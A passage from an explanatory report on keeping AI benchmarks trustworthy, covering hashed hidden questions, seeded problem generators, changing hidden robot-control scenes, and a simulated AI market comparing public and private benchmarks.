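Someone independent has to read the questions to check that they are good and fit the published description, because hashes can't show either. Morla and colleagues asked one practitioner in each of the test's three fields to rate every profile, and the practitioners agreed with 40 of the 48 difficulty labels. A host that publishes its rules for writing questions should add a secret random string to each item before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could generate likely questions and look for matching hashes.

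Morla and colleagues give a developer a "verified" score only after they run the agent on the hidden items themselves. None of the results in their paper is verified, since they submitted all of them and labelled them self-reported. The hashes are in place, but the system for verifying outside entries has been designed and not yet built.

A benchmark can also generate new questions for each round. Trashchenkov publishes a generator that takes a public engineering problem and changes its numbers, such as the demand for electricity or the position of a fault. A secret starting number, called a seed, determines the changes, so outsiders can inspect how the generator works without knowing which cases it will produce. The generator keeps a case only if the reference solver can solve it and small changes to that solution don't improve the score.

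Trashchenkov tested the generator by making eight versions of each of the 41 kinds of problem. The solver found a valid solution to all 328 versions, and for 40 of the 41 kinds, all eight versions were different. Three agents then tried one public case and one new hidden case of each kind.

| Agent | Average public score | Average hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 0.973 | 0.995 |
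| Cursor with Composer 2.5 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.951 | 0.973 |

The hidden scores were no lower than the public ones, so there is no sign that the agents had memorised the public cases. But each difference was only about one case out of 41, and all three agents scored close to the maximum. The public cases were also new, which gave developers little time to train on them. The experiment shows that the generator produces usable questions, but not yet that it prevents inflated scores. Developers can also generate their own cases to practise on, as they can with a published recipe for partners.

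The third approach is to change the hidden questions with every submission. *RoboColiseum* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for controlling simulated robots that scores each entry on two sets of hidden scenes. The ranking is based on a fixed set that is the same for everyone, while a second set changes with each submission and serves only as a check. If an entry does much better on the fixed scenes than on the changing ones, its developer may have fitted it to the fixed set, and the organisers can keep it off the leaderboard.

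Ranking entries on the changing scenes would give developers less to overfit, but some entries would get easier scenes by chance. Ranking them on a fixed set avoids this, but works only if the organisers can tell overfitting from chance. Suppose each set has 250 attempts and scores on single attempts have a standard deviation of 30 points. The gap between an honest entry's average scores on the two sets would then have a standard error of about 2.7 points. If the organisers excluded every entry with a gap above 5 points, they would exclude about 3% of honest ones.

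Yin and colleagues have not tested how well the check works, and they say the threshold for excluding an entry still needs study. A simple test would be to train one robot controller on the fixed scenes and another on different scenes, then see whether the check flags only the first.

### A simulated market for AI models

Hidden questions may also affect what developers build and which models people choose. Nobody can run the real AI market twice, once with public tests and once with private ones, so Dave and colleagues simulated it. Their simulation has six developers, a benchmark organiser, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of users, which interact over 40 monthly rounds. The developers, regulator and funders are controlled by language models in one version and by simple rules in the other. Users follow rules in both.

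Each developer's AI has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. Each benchmark gives these abilities different weights. Apart from random error, an AI's score is

score = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + c₆w₆

where c is its level of each ability and w is the weight the benchmark gives that ability. The published score is the best so far. User satisfaction depends on the same abilities, but weighted by what users need. The researchers measure the gap between the two:

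gap = published score − user satisfaction

For each benchmark, they count mainly the users whose needs are closest to what it tests. They compare five conditions.

| Condition | Design of the benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Public only | All 13 are public |
| Baseline | Eight public, three partly private, two private |
| Mostly private | Hidden questions test a slightly different mix of abilities from the public ones |
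| Private only | All 13 are private, and the mix differs more |
| Private with the same weights | Hidden questions test the same mix as the public ones |

When language models made the decisions, moving from public only to private only narrowed the gap on ten of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs. When simple rules made the decisions, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks and widened on four, including the same three.

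The reason is the change in weights. Suppose an AI scores 0.8 for reasoning and 0.5 for knowledge, and user satisfaction is 0.58. The public version of one benchmark puts 65% of its weight on knowledge and 35% on reasoning, while the hidden version puts 45% on knowledge and 55% on reasoning. A second benchmark has the same weights with the two abilities swapped.

| | Mainly a knowledge test | Mainly a reasoning test |
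|---|---|---|
| Public score | 0.605 | 0.695 |
| Hidden score | 0.665 | 0.635 |
| Gap with public questions | 0.025 | 0.115 |
| Gap with hidden questions | 0.085 | 0.055 |

The AI stays equally useful to people, but its stronger reasoning raises its score on the hidden knowledge test. This happens with Clinical Reasoning in the simulation. The 13 benchmarks together reward reasoning more than knowledge, so developers improve their models' reasoning, and the models then score higher on the hidden clinical questions than their usefulness warrants.

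The simulation is therefore better evidence about mismatched questions than about secrecy. When the hidden questions tested the same mix of abilities as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs. In the runs with simple rules, 93% to 96% of the change in the gap came directly from scoring the same abilities with different weights, and very little came from developers changing what they built.

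The results also depend on the researchers' choices, including the hidden weights, which they set themselves. When they added a test of specialist knowledge to the opening set of benchmarks, the gaps for Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened in the runs with simple rules. When they counted only users who care most about safety, the gaps for four of the 13 benchmarks switched from narrowing to widening or the reverse. The researchers also didn't tell the simulated developers to work out what the hidden questions rewarded, which a real company might try to do.

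Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and have not tested whether any real private benchmark behaves this way. A host could test its own benchmark by using many models' scores on the public and hidden questions to work out which abilities improve scores on each set. Choosing the hidden questions at random, as Epoch did with the 50 solutions it withheld, makes a large mismatch less likely, but a set that small can still be unrepresentative by chance.
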